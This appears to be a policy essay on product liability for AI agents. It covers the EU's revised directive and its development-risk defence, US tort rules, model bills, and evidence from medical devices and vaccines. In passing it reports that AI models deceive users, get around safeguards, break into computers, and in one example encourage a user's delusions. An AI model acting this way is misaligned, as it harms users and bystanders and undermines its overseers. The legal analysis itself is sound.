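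Lawyers often use "state of the art" as another name for the development-risk defence, as Baird (2026) does in a survey of the new European rules. For AI, it matters whether a defence concerns what developers could have discovered or what they could have built. Developers have known for years that their models sometimes deceive users or get around restrictions, but they don't know how to build a capable agent that never does. That may show that no safer design was feasible, but it doesn't show that the danger was undiscoverable.

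In 2001 the High Court in London ruled on claims by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some bags carried the virus but for several years had no test to tell which. The judge held that the development-risk defence was unavailable once the risk was known. A Dutch court had accepted the defence two years earlier in a similar case about HIV.

Following industry custom is a weaker defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few other tugs carried them either. Common practice can help show that a company took reasonable care, but a court can decide that the whole industry was careless.

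### The revised European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the *Directive on liability for defective products*, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into their own law. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original wording would have started coverage a day later.

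Under the directive, software is a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. A victim must show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the directive's preamble, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew.

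Under the 1985 rules, the defence depended only on what was discoverable when the product went on sale. The new rules also cover the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases an agent in January, researchers show in June that such agents sometimes delete backups, and in September the agent wipes a family's computer. The developer would have been excused under the old rules but probably not under the new ones, because it could still have updated the agent after June. Some doubt remains because the new wording refers to the date of sale "or" the period of control, and a developer could argue that it may choose the earlier date. The preamble doesn't settle the point, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another repeats the "or".

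Manufacturers can also escape liability if a defect arose after the sale, but the directive removes this exemption for software under their control, including software that lacks a necessary safety update. It doesn't remove the development-risk defence.

Continuing control therefore does more for victims of ordinary accidents than for victims of a catastrophe. If the same flaw causes a hundred small accidents, the developer can plead ignorance only until someone could have discovered the flaw, perhaps after the first few. A catastrophe may happen without earlier accidents to reveal the flaw. In the example, most of the pressure to choose the tool comes from liability for the catastrophe, so the defence is most useful to the firm in the case where steering most depends on holding it liable.

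The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which could help victims. Courts have yet to decide how far this sentence limits the defence. It would almost abolish the defence for agents if read on its own, but it appears in a passage about what makes a product defective. A preamble can also only guide the interpretation of a directive's articles, not override them.

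The directive also leaves out much of the harm that agents do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent lost. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed for the attack on its systems, because it is a company. People whose Medicare files an agent opened couldn't have claimed for the loss of privacy alone.

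The directive also does not cover an agent that its developer has neither sold nor used commercially in the EU. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) cites incidents during testing as one reason for renewed interest in a separate European law on AI liability, after the EU withdrew an earlier proposal.

These gaps have the same effect on the solvent firm as the defence. If more than 36% of the catastrophe's cost came from losses that the directive excludes, such as losses to companies, the firm would build the agent unless another law made it pay for them.

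### How member states have used their freedom

Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the development-risk defence. They can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific product categories, and only if the exclusion serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. A government that proposes one must notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

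Most countries that have made their choice public are keeping the defence. Covington's law blog Inside Privacy (June 2026) listed nine: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany excludes it for genetic engineering products. Germany published its final act in October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), parliament changed only the rules on disclosing evidence in the government's draft.

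Finland is the exception, as it had no development-risk defence under the old directive and plans to continue without one. Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the old rules, but a few months before the deadline for the new ones, Reed Smith found no public sign that it had begun implementing them.

None of the exclusions in these surveys is aimed at AI. A government could try to exclude the defence for general-purpose agents and keep it for tools, which would amount to graded liability within the existing directive. But a single country would have little influence. Finland, for example, has about 1% of the EU's population, so no developer is likely to redesign its agent for Finnish law. The invented firm would prefer the tool only if the countries that excluded the defence accounted for at least 64% of the expected damages, assuming courts everywhere else excused the catastrophe.

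### The American version

In most American states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In Europe, the developer has to prove the defence that the risk could not have been known. If the evidence about what anyone could have known is evenly balanced, the developer therefore wins in those American states but loses in Europe.

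A victim could argue that a tool was the reasonable alternative to an agent. But American courts have often refused to treat a different kind of product as a safer design of the same one, so the argument would be stronger if the proposed alternative were an agent with fewer permissions rather than a system that only gives advice.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the model for Aguirre's top level, doesn't require a defect, but courts normally limit it to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington refused to make a blasting company pay after vibration and noise frightened a farmer's mink into killing their young. An AI catastrophe of a completely unexpected kind could also fall outside the rule. A statute would need wording as broad as that of Aguirre's proposal, which covers "any harm" that a system causes, to include such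 a catastrophe.

### A reward for novelty

The defence is easiest to use for products that nobody understands well, such as a new kind of agent with no long record of errors. A tool that radiologists have used for years has such a record, so the company selling it can't call another error of the same kind undiscoverable.

Suppose the invented firm could choose between two agents, each earning $10bn and doing $1bn of ordinary harm. The first uses a design that researchers have studied for years. It has a 1% chance of causing a $500bn catastrophe, and no court would excuse the firm. The second uses a new design with a 2% chance of a catastrophe of the same size, but the defence would spare the firm liability for it. After expected liability, the firm nets $4bn from the familiar agent and $9bn from the new one. It therefore builds the new agent, even though that agent's expected harm of $11bn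 exceeds the $10bn it earns.

The firm only has to expect that any disaster would be of a kind nobody had seen before. It doesn't need to know the 2% figure. It can also believe that its agent might cause a catastrophe but have no idea how, just as drug companies know that some new medicines will turn out to be harmful but not which ones.

### Should companies pay for what nobody could know?

The usual case for the defence is that liability can't make anyone guard against a danger nobody knows about. Faure, Visscher and Weber (2016), in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, attribute this view to Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, who also apply it to activity levels, because a company can't work out how much of something to do if it doesn't know what harm to expect. It might give up the activity, and the public would lose the benefits.

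Another danger is that companies keep selling an old product with familiar risks when a new one would be safer. Vaccines are the standard example. American manufacturers agreed to supply a swine flu vaccine only after the federal government offered to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit over it.

The argument about care is too strong for AI. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, release it to a few customers first, and make it easy to shut down. These precautions reduce the damage from failures that nobody has imagined. Building a tool instead of an agent is a similar precaution, because a system that can't act has fewer ways to go wrong. A firm can see the value of such precautions with only a rough idea of how often new technology fails badly.

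The argument about withdrawal is partly an objection to steering itself. If fear of unknown liabilities led companies to give up agents, Aguirre's supporters would count that as a success. But abolishing the defence for every product could also discourage new tools, such as software that reads medical scans in an unfamiliar way, and that should worry them. Excluding only agents from the defence would avoid this.

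In October 2026, when European lawmakers were divided over reviving AI liability rules, a Green member of parliament attacked the use of innovation as an excuse, remarking that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But engineers know why chargers explode, so a charger's maker could hardly argue that the risk was unknowable. That defence is harder to judge when a new product fails in a new way.

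The defence also weakens the incentive that strict liability gives companies to investigate risks. Suppose the firm could spend $0.1bn on inventing a test with a 50% chance of exposing the agent's catastrophic flaw in time to fix it. The test would reduce expected harm to the public by $2.5bn. Without the defence, a solvent firm would save the same amount in expected damages, so it would pay for the test. If a court were certain to excuse the undiscovered flaw, the firm would save nothing. A successful test might even increase the firm's liability, because similar flaws in its later agents would then be discoverable and the defence would no longer cover them.

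The defence for unknowable risks covers flaws that only tests not yet invented could reveal. It should fail if an existing test would have exposed the flaw, because the flaw was then discoverable. Developers therefore still have a reason to run existing tests.

Faure and colleagues propose that courts accept the defence only if further research would have cost more than it was expected to be worth. The firm would fail this test, because spending $0.1bn on research would have reduced expected harm by $2.5bn. Faure and colleagues would also expect companies that can acquire knowledge cheaply to know more, in some cases more than the current state of science. This would apply to leading AI developers, because they can study their own models before release, while outside testers can do so only if the developer gives them access. But a judge would have to estimate what research might have found,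 and hindsight could make almost any disaster look easy to foresee. A company that feared this might do too much research or take too many precautions.

### When custom protects agents

*Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that courts judge companies largely by custom and conventional technology, which works like a tax on innovators and a subsidy for companies that copy. If a copier's product and an innovator's product cause the same accident, the copier can show that it followed common practice, while the innovator has no established practice to cite.

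Whether custom offsets the bias toward novel agents depends on what is customary. When agents were rare, a developer that sold only tools could say it was following normal practice. By late 2026 agents had become a main product of the leading developers, so an agent with the usual safeguards was the conventional choice. A company that tried an unusual safety design or an ambitious new tool might find that choice harder to defend. An agent developer could have relied on the novelty of its product at first and on common practice later.

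The European directive gives less room for a defence based on common practice, which isn't one of its exemptions. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. Common practice could still influence how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

### Whether warnings have made agent failures knowable

In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers using the defence are judged against the most advanced knowledge that was accessible when the product went on sale. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, thought a single expert's warning could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if most experts disagreed. His example of inaccessible knowledge was a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal.

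Warnings about AI agents are easier to find. In their own system cards, developers describe deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and newspapers around the world covered the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic has warned its investors about catastrophic incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers should assess. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must also allocate responsibility for overseeing and managing such risks. A company that has assigned responsibility for a risk will struggle to persuade a court that the risk could not have been known.

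Under the directive, the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A company could admit that experts had warned about agents in general but insist that nobody could have found this particular flaw. The outcome then depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. If the defect is that the agent breaks into computers to finish its task, it was public knowledge by the autumn of 2026. If the defect is that the agent shuts down a hospital's backup power when two software updates conflict, perhaps nobody had thought of it. The English ruling on infected blood supports the broad description, and the Dutch one supports the narrow. Courts are unlikely to accept a warning as broad as "AI could be dangerous", because then no AI product could ever qualify for the defence.

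Break-ins like those of 2026 therefore probably count in law as knowable risks, but an unprecedented catastrophe might not. If the invented firm expects the defence to fail for the three-quarters of its catastrophe risk that researchers have described in detail, and to succeed for the rest, the agent nets $5.25bn and the firm still builds the tool. If late payment reduced the remaining liability by another fifth, the agent would net $6bn and the firm would build the agent instead.

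A legislature could reduce the doubt by listing failures that developers may not call undiscoverable, such as deception, unauthorised access and resistance to shutdown. The Future of Life Institute's model bill comes close by barring developers from arguing that a model acted on its own. EU member states have less freedom. They can depart from the defence only for categories of product, so they would first have to define an agent.

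## Whether liability on deployers reaches developers

Even if no defence applies, the company that pays for harm caused by an agent may not be the one that chose to build the agent. A developer trains the model, and a deployer uses it in a product or business. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to companies that sell dangerous items. For example, a company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage, but the company that sold it the dynamite usually isn't.

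If the invented firm can pay in full and all the liability for its products reaches it, its liability is $5.8bn higher for the agent than for the tool. It builds the tool only if that gap is at least $4bn, so more than 69% of the liability must reach it.

### The pass-through argument

In theory, it may not matter whether the law makes the developer or the deployer liable. Suppose the firm would earn a profit of $10bn from its agent if the businesses that deploy it owed nothing for the harm. If the law makes those businesses liable and they expect to pay $6bn in damages, they will pay the firm $6bn less for the agent. The firm's profit falls to $4bn, the same as if it were liable itself. By the same reasoning, it would earn $5.8bn from the tool, so it builds the tool even if no victim ever sues the firm.

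This works only if deployers can pay the damages, know the risk, and are free to bargain over price and terms. They must also bear the cost themselves. If they recovered a third of it by raising their own prices, only 67% would reach the developer, which would then build the agent.

### Deployers that can't pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products such as guns and lawnmowers, which can injure people other than the buyer. In their model, competing manufacturers spend x on the safety of each unit, and the buyer spends y on using it carefully. The unit has a probability π(x, y) of doing harm d to a stranger, so its full cost to society is x + y + π(x, y)·d.

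A liable buyer who can pay d bears that whole cost, because he pays x in the price, spends y on care and expects to pay π·d in damages. He therefore uses the product carefully, demands the right safety features and buys the right amount, so the best rule is to make him alone liable.

If the buyer has only w, less than d, he expects to pay only π·w in liability. He takes too little care, buys too much and won't pay for enough safety. Hay and Spier's solution is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the buyer pays what he can and the manufacturer pays the remaining d − w. The manufacturer adds π·(d − w) to the price, so the buyer again faces the full cost when he decides whether to buy. After buying, he still takes too little care, because he can lose only w.

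The table applies these rules to the invented firm, in billions of dollars, assuming strict liability and a developer that can pay in full.

| Who is liable | Deployers | Agent nets | Tool nets | Developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Can pay in full and know the risk | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |
| Deployers | Have $1bn each | 9.0 | 5.8 | Agent |
| Deployers | Can pay in full, but put the risk of catastrophe at 0.3% | 7.5 | 5.8 | Agent |
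| Deployers first, then the developer | Have $1bn each | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |

If only deployers are liable, each would need more than $320bn before the developer preferred the tool. Few companies have that much. Joint and several liability works much like residual liability here, because victims can collect from the developer whatever the deployer can't pay. But if the developer has only $50bn, it and the deployer together can lose at most $51bn, so the developer builds the agent.

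Residual liability can also drive away careful customers while reckless ones stay. Suppose 1,000 deployers want an agent and none of them could pay any damages. 900 are careful, and each does $1,000 of expected harm and values the agent at $8,000 more than it costs to supply. The other 100 are reckless, and each does $100,000 of expected harm and values the agent at $150,000 more than it costs to supply. A developer that can't tell them apart has to add the average harm, $10,900, to its price, so the careful deployers stop buying. The developer must then add $100,000, which the reckless deployers are still willing to pay. The rule prevents $0.9m of harm and eliminates $7.2m of benefits, while the reckless deployers still do $10m of harm.

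Hay and Spier find that in such cases it may be better not to hold the manufacturer liable at all. Their result assumes that manufacturers can't distinguish between buyers. But an AI developer can watch for reckless users and charge them more or cut them off, unless it has published its model for anyone to download.

Hay and Spier also find that if manufacturers can't see how rich each buyer is, solvent buyers end up with products that are safer than they should be. A plausible reason is that only buyers who expect to pay for accidents value the extra safety, so a very safe product attracts the customers who leave the manufacturer with the least to pay. A bank might therefore choose a tool where an agent would have been worth the risk. Economists regard this excess safety as a distortion, but people who want to steer firms toward tools might welcome it.

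### Deployers that don't know the risk

In Hay and Spier's model, buyers can see how safe a product is, but AI deployers mostly can't. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in July 2026, argues that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. A deployer might have only the system card and the results of a few weeks of its own trials. As the table shows, a deployer that thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.3% won't steer the developer toward the tool, even if it can pay in full.

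Deployers and users may also misjudge themselves. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a system that sometimes needs its user to take over, such as a partly self-driving car. In its numerical example, a system with low autonomy needs its user 60% of the time, and each intervention causes an average of 20 units of harm. A system with high autonomy needs its user only 20% of the time, but the user pays less attention, so each intervention causes an average of 30 units. Expected harm is therefore 12 units with low autonomy and 6 with high autonomy.

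A quarter of users don't realise that they are inattentive, so their inattention doesn't lead them to pay extra for a system that needs them less often. If the manufacturer sells to everyone and users bear the harm, it earns 11 from low autonomy and 7 from high autonomy, after development costs of 5 and 25. If the manufacturer bears the harm instead, it loses 1 from low autonomy and earns 1 from high autonomy. Moving liability to the manufacturer therefore leads it to build the more autonomous system.

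The firm then has a further incentive to raise its price and sell only to the users who understand their own inattention, because it can earn 2 instead of 1. The remaining quarter of users go without the system and do 10 units of harm, compared with 6 if they had bought it.

Here liability steers the manufacturer away from the more limited product, because Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the AI does better than an inattentive person. That may be true of driving. The hypothetical agent does more harm than the tool, so liability would steer its developer toward the tool. Moving liability from deployers to developers would favour whichever design does less of the harm that developers have to pay for, and for some products that will be the agent.

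### What contracts do with liability

Companies can use contracts to change who pays. A disclaimer denies the seller's responsibility for certain losses, a cap limits what the seller can owe the customer, and an indemnity requires one side to cover the other's damages.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional that companies sell software "as-is" and disclaim all liability in long contracts that consumers have little power to negotiate. Contracts between businesses often cap liability at about a year's fees. If a booking company paid a developer $100,000 a year for a model, and then paid $5m to people its agent had harmed, such a cap would let it recover at most $100,000 from the developer.

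The developer's terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so the gym customer who lost his place can still sue the developer. But if the deployer has promised an indemnity, the developer can recover its losses from the deployer.

*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the model bill for lawmakers, claims that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the AI model. The claim fits how companies sell other software, but it comes from an advocacy group, and neither the summary nor the bill names such a contract.

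Indemnities can also favour the customer. Ball reports that cloud computing companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses of their services, often out of their own funds. He thinks an AI company free to set its terms might share much less risk with a hospital than with a florist. Developers would then bear the liability for small risks and leave their customers with the large ones, which matter most for steering.

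An indemnity from a poor deployer is nearly worthless to the developer, because the deployer can't pay. If the deployer is rich and knows the risk, the indemnity changes little, because the deployer will insist on a lower price in return. Indemnities most weaken the developer's incentive to build tools instead of agents when a rich deployer underestimates the risk, as a bank might if it treated the clause as routine.

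### Laws that reach developers

California's AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault, so a developer can still blame the deployer. A letter of support published by the University of San Diego (2025) argues that the law merely clarifies what even its opponents agree should be the rule.

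The federal AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would give people a right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles, according to Ramakrishnan. It had apparently not become law by November 2026, when Dickinson Wright found no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's July bill goes much further than AB 316. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model did harm, a victim could collect the full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm. The bill would void contracts that oblige another company to indemnify the developer, as well as terms that waive or limit claims under the act. A developer that paid a victim could still recover part of the money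 from a deployer, based on how much each contributed to the harm.

The template bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, so it would cover start-ups that use one. Yet the institute assures lawmakers in its summary that liability would fall only on frontier developers and not on start-ups. The bill has no force unless a state enacts it.

It is also less strict than the institute's model bill on catastrophes. A victim would have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law, which for a design usually means that its risks outweighed its benefits. The bill does tell courts to consider whether the controls suit the system's autonomy:

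- If a person directs the model interactively, that person should be able to approve each action or output.
- If a person only supervises it, they should be able to monitor it and intervene in real time.
- If it runs by itself within a limited domain, the developer should set its limits in advance, keep monitoring it and be able to halt it.

Controls that are unusable in practice would not clear the developer, so a record of users clicking "approve" without reading would give it little protection. But a developer whose agent had good controls might owe nothing, even for a catastrophe. The bill would therefore encourage building agents with good controls more than building tools.

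### Agents assembled from tools

A developer can sell only a tool and still supply the main part of an agent. Suppose its chat model only answers questions, and a small company writes a program that prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, sends back the result and repeats. Together, the model and the program form an agent that can book gym classes or break into a computer.

Ramakrishnan thinks it would go too far to hold developers strictly liable for whatever others build on their models. He imagines a university that negligently adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Courts have also been reluctant to hold makers of non-defective components strictly liable for other companies' defective products, partly because nobody could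 insure against every possible use.

But if the law exempted developers entirely, the hypothetical firm could license its most capable model to small companies that couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and let them add the loop. It could earn up to $9bn that way, compared with $5.8bn from its tool.

The July bill would close most of this gap. A developer would avoid liability only by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count as such an alteration, nor would any change the developer should have known that releasing the model would make possible. Leading developers publish instructions for building agents on their models, so they could hardly claim that an agent loop was unforeseeable.

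Holding a firm liable for agents that others build from its tool can also make tools less attractive. Suppose the firm sells its tool, and small companies turn copies of it into agents that carry a 0.5% chance of a $500bn catastrophe. If the firm is liable for that, the tool nets $3.3bn, less than the $4bn the firm would net by building the agent itself. The firm prefers the tool only if the added risk is below 0.36%. It could lower the risk by making the tool harder to convert. If $0.5bn of monitoring and access limits cut the risk to 0.1%, the tool would net $4.8bn.

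### Harm without a deployer

When a developer's agents do harm during training, testing or internal work, there is no customer to demand a lower price, so the developer bears any liability directly. That liability may be limited, because product liability covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. As Ramakrishnan points out, it therefore does not cover internal use, the theft of a poorly secured model, or copies given to a trusted tester. It also does not cover many open-weight releases, although it may apply if the developer published the model for commercial gain.

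In his example, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The developer never sold or distributed the model, so the brother has no product liability claim.

Negligence could cover all these cases. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision by Florida's highest court, which held that an organisation keeping anthrax must take care to prevent anyone from stealing it and using it to kill. But a careful developer owes nothing under negligence. Suppose the invented firm sells the tool and keeps the agent for its own research, where the agent is worth $2bn and carries the full 1% risk of catastrophe. Under negligence, a careful firm nets $7.8bn. Strict liability for internal use would reduce that to $2.8bn, so the firm would give up the agent and keep the $5.8bn from the tool.

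The July bill seems intended to cover internal use, since its definition of a deployer includes people who use a model for their own purposes. But it relies on each state's existing product liability law and doesn't expressly remove the requirement of a sale, so a developer could argue that a sale is still necessary. Ramakrishnan warns against stretching product liability this far. If courts applied it to models that developers release without a commercial motive, they might also have to apply it to a hobbyist who downloads one and puts it in a free app. Aguirre's proposal avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a sale.

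### Liability for what users do on purpose

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball objects that tort law encourages people to sue the richest defendant they can plausibly blame instead of the most culpable one. If the driver who hits your car has no insurance or savings, you may sue the carmaker over a design that might have made the crash worse. By the same logic, if a thief used an AI agent to empty strangers' bank accounts, the victims would sue the developer.

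Ramakrishnan shares part of this concern. He describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals someone's cryptocurrency. Making the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well seems wrong to him, and he thinks virtually all courts would agree. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't foresee every way to abuse it. But he also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. He wants courts to use negligence law to decide when a developer should have guarded against misuse.

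One possible answer to Ball comes from Hay and Spier's model, in which making the manufacturer cover what the culprit can't pay gives it a reason to design a product that is harder to abuse. This is a good argument where the developer can easily stop criminals, for example by blocking accounts that attack banks. It is weaker for the programming teacher, because a developer can't easily teach honest students while refusing dishonest ones.

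Ball would prefer companies to divide most AI risks by contract. AI systems working for each side would negotiate the terms, and developers that took part would be protected against tort claims. One reader replied in the comments that the main question is what a careless developer owes to injured people who have no contract with it. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide for bystanders, but neither side has much reason to offer them generous terms unless the law requires it.

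He also says his scheme alone would probably not cover catastrophes, so it would leave out the liability that makes the invented firm choose the tool.

Liability for misuse steers firms toward tools only if criminals can do more damage with agents. If misuse did $2bn of expected harm with the agent and $1.5bn with the tool, making the developer pay for it would add just $0.5bn more to the agent's cost than to the tool's. If the tool could only draft a fraudster's emails while the agent could run the whole fraud, misuse of the tool might do only $0.2bn of harm, and the difference would be $1.8bn.

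## What other industries show about liability and the direction of research

Even if a developer is held liable, it may not move its research from agents to tools. It could cut its research, or keep working on agents and make them safer. Steering requires the developer to switch to a different kind of product, and of these three responses, that one has the least evidence from other industries.

### Why safer agents come before tools

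Galasso and Luo (2019), two economists whose studies supply much of the evidence, explain the difference with a simple model in *Punishing Robots*. A firm sells an old product, O, and decides how hard to work on a new one, N. Its best level of effort is

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)·H,

where b is a product's profit before liability, r is the chance that it injures someone, and H is what an injury costs the firm. If the result is negative, the firm does no research on the new product. Higher liability therefore encourages research on products safer than the firm's current one and discourages research on riskier ones.

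Suppose the invented firm already sells its agent. A safer agent that earned the same $10bn would be worth some research at any level of liability, because the firm would keep every dollar of damages it avoided. The tool would earn $4bn less, so the firm would research only safer agents until the liability gap passed $4bn.

A firm that sells the tool and is still developing the agent responds to a smaller liability gap. A $2bn gap would halve its gain from the agent and, in this model, its research effort. In late 2026, however, the leading developers already sell agents.

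### Safer versions of the same product

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that average liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, but very high costs lowered it. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, which suggests that firms were designing safer products.

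But companies that invent a lot may sell newer and riskier products, and pay more for insurance for that reason. Total research spending also can't show whether a company put a better guard on its saw or stopped making saws.

Changes in state law allow a better comparison. Between 1985 and 2005, some American states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) found that inventors in a state patented about 14% fewer medical devices when the state had a cap. The caps made no difference to patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general slump in invention probably does not explain the drop. The effect was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics.

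The caps protected doctors and hospitals, not the companies that made the devices. Doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and Galasso and Luo conclude that the caps weakened this demand. A bank liable for its agents might similarly pay for software that monitors them, which would make agents safer and probably easier to sell.

Two other results from the study are also discouraging for steering. Most of the response came after five years, which is longer than commercial AI agents have existed. The caps also had no significant effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, measured by citations from later patents. If AI is similar, liability will influence routine improvements more than breakthroughs.

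The closest comparison to the choice between agents and tools comes from medical scanners. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed picture. The New York Times then ran more than twenty articles on the dangers of medical radiation. Manufacturers could respond by making their X-ray and CT scanners safer, or by doing more research on ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which don't use X-rays.

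Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents for controlling radiation with patents for other features of the same machines. After 2010, radiation-control patents rose by about 110% relative to the others. With other comparison groups, the increase was between 36% and 87%. Patents for MRI and ultrasound, which can substitute for radiation scanners, rose by only about 10%. Galasso and Luo infer that making radiation scanners safer was more profitable than developing substitutes.

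The percentages make the difference look bigger than it was, though. The 110% increase amounted to about 14 extra patents a year, because few companies had patented radiation controls before. MRI and ultrasound had probably been producing more than 140 patents a year, in which case a 10% increase added more than 14. So some research probably moved toward the safer kind of machine, but the change in direction was much sharper within radiation scanners.

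Manufacturers made small safety fixes, such as adding alerts, but they also revived a long-unused method of building images with far less radiation, even though it was slower and the images were worse. An AI developer could make a similar tradeoff by releasing a slower agent that asks permission more often.

Hospitals and patients became more worried about radiation in 2009, so they wanted safer machines, but liability law didn't change. The study therefore shows what companies do when customers fear a product, and customers have less reason to fear an agent that harms only strangers.

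### When producers withdraw

Liability has sometimes stopped research without producing a safer substitute. In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants but could afford to pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost over $40m.

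DuPont told its customers in 1993 that the costs of dealing with implant makers had become unpredictable and excessive. It stopped supplying companies that made permanent implants, and so did several other large suppliers. In a survey from that time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mostly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had started the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips, fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. Companies that moved their research from implants to other devices could account for at most 17% of this effect, and the rest appears to be research that nobody did. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability,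 and implant patents recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo warn that something similar could happen in AI if large suppliers sell to many small companies that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. A developer that trains a general-purpose model is in roughly DuPont's position. But implants were a negligible part of DuPont's business, while agents probably bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Developers are therefore more likely to stop serving a small, risky market, such as agents that give medical treatment, than to stop selling agents altogether.

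Withdrawing also didn't change DuPont's own research. The company kept patenting new polymers at about the same rate, because it could sell them to carmakers and textile firms. An AI developer that refused to supply companies building agents could likewise keep improving the same model for its other customers. Its refusal would reduce the number of agents in use but barely change the direction of its research.

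Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself tend to slow its release of new products temporarily. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass litigation over a type of device, it was around 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type in a given year. The litigation typically lasted about seven years, and the company's rate of new products recovered from about the second year after it ended. The companies didn't patent less or leave the market for good, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation appear to have been safer.

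One reason for the pause is that a redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the original was defective. Companies may therefore delay improvements until the lawsuits are over. An AI developer whose lawyers warned of the same risk might postpone a safer agent rather than replace its current one with a tool. But the sample contains lawsuits over only 28 of about 2,100 types of device, and nearly all of those lawsuits led to settlements, so it is weak evidence of what a clear defeat in court would do.

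### The vaccine makers

Liability can drive companies to stop making a product that society badly needs, as it did with a childhood vaccine in the United States. Parents sued manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they believed had caused brain damage. Later research gave little support to that belief. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court said that parents filed nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short.

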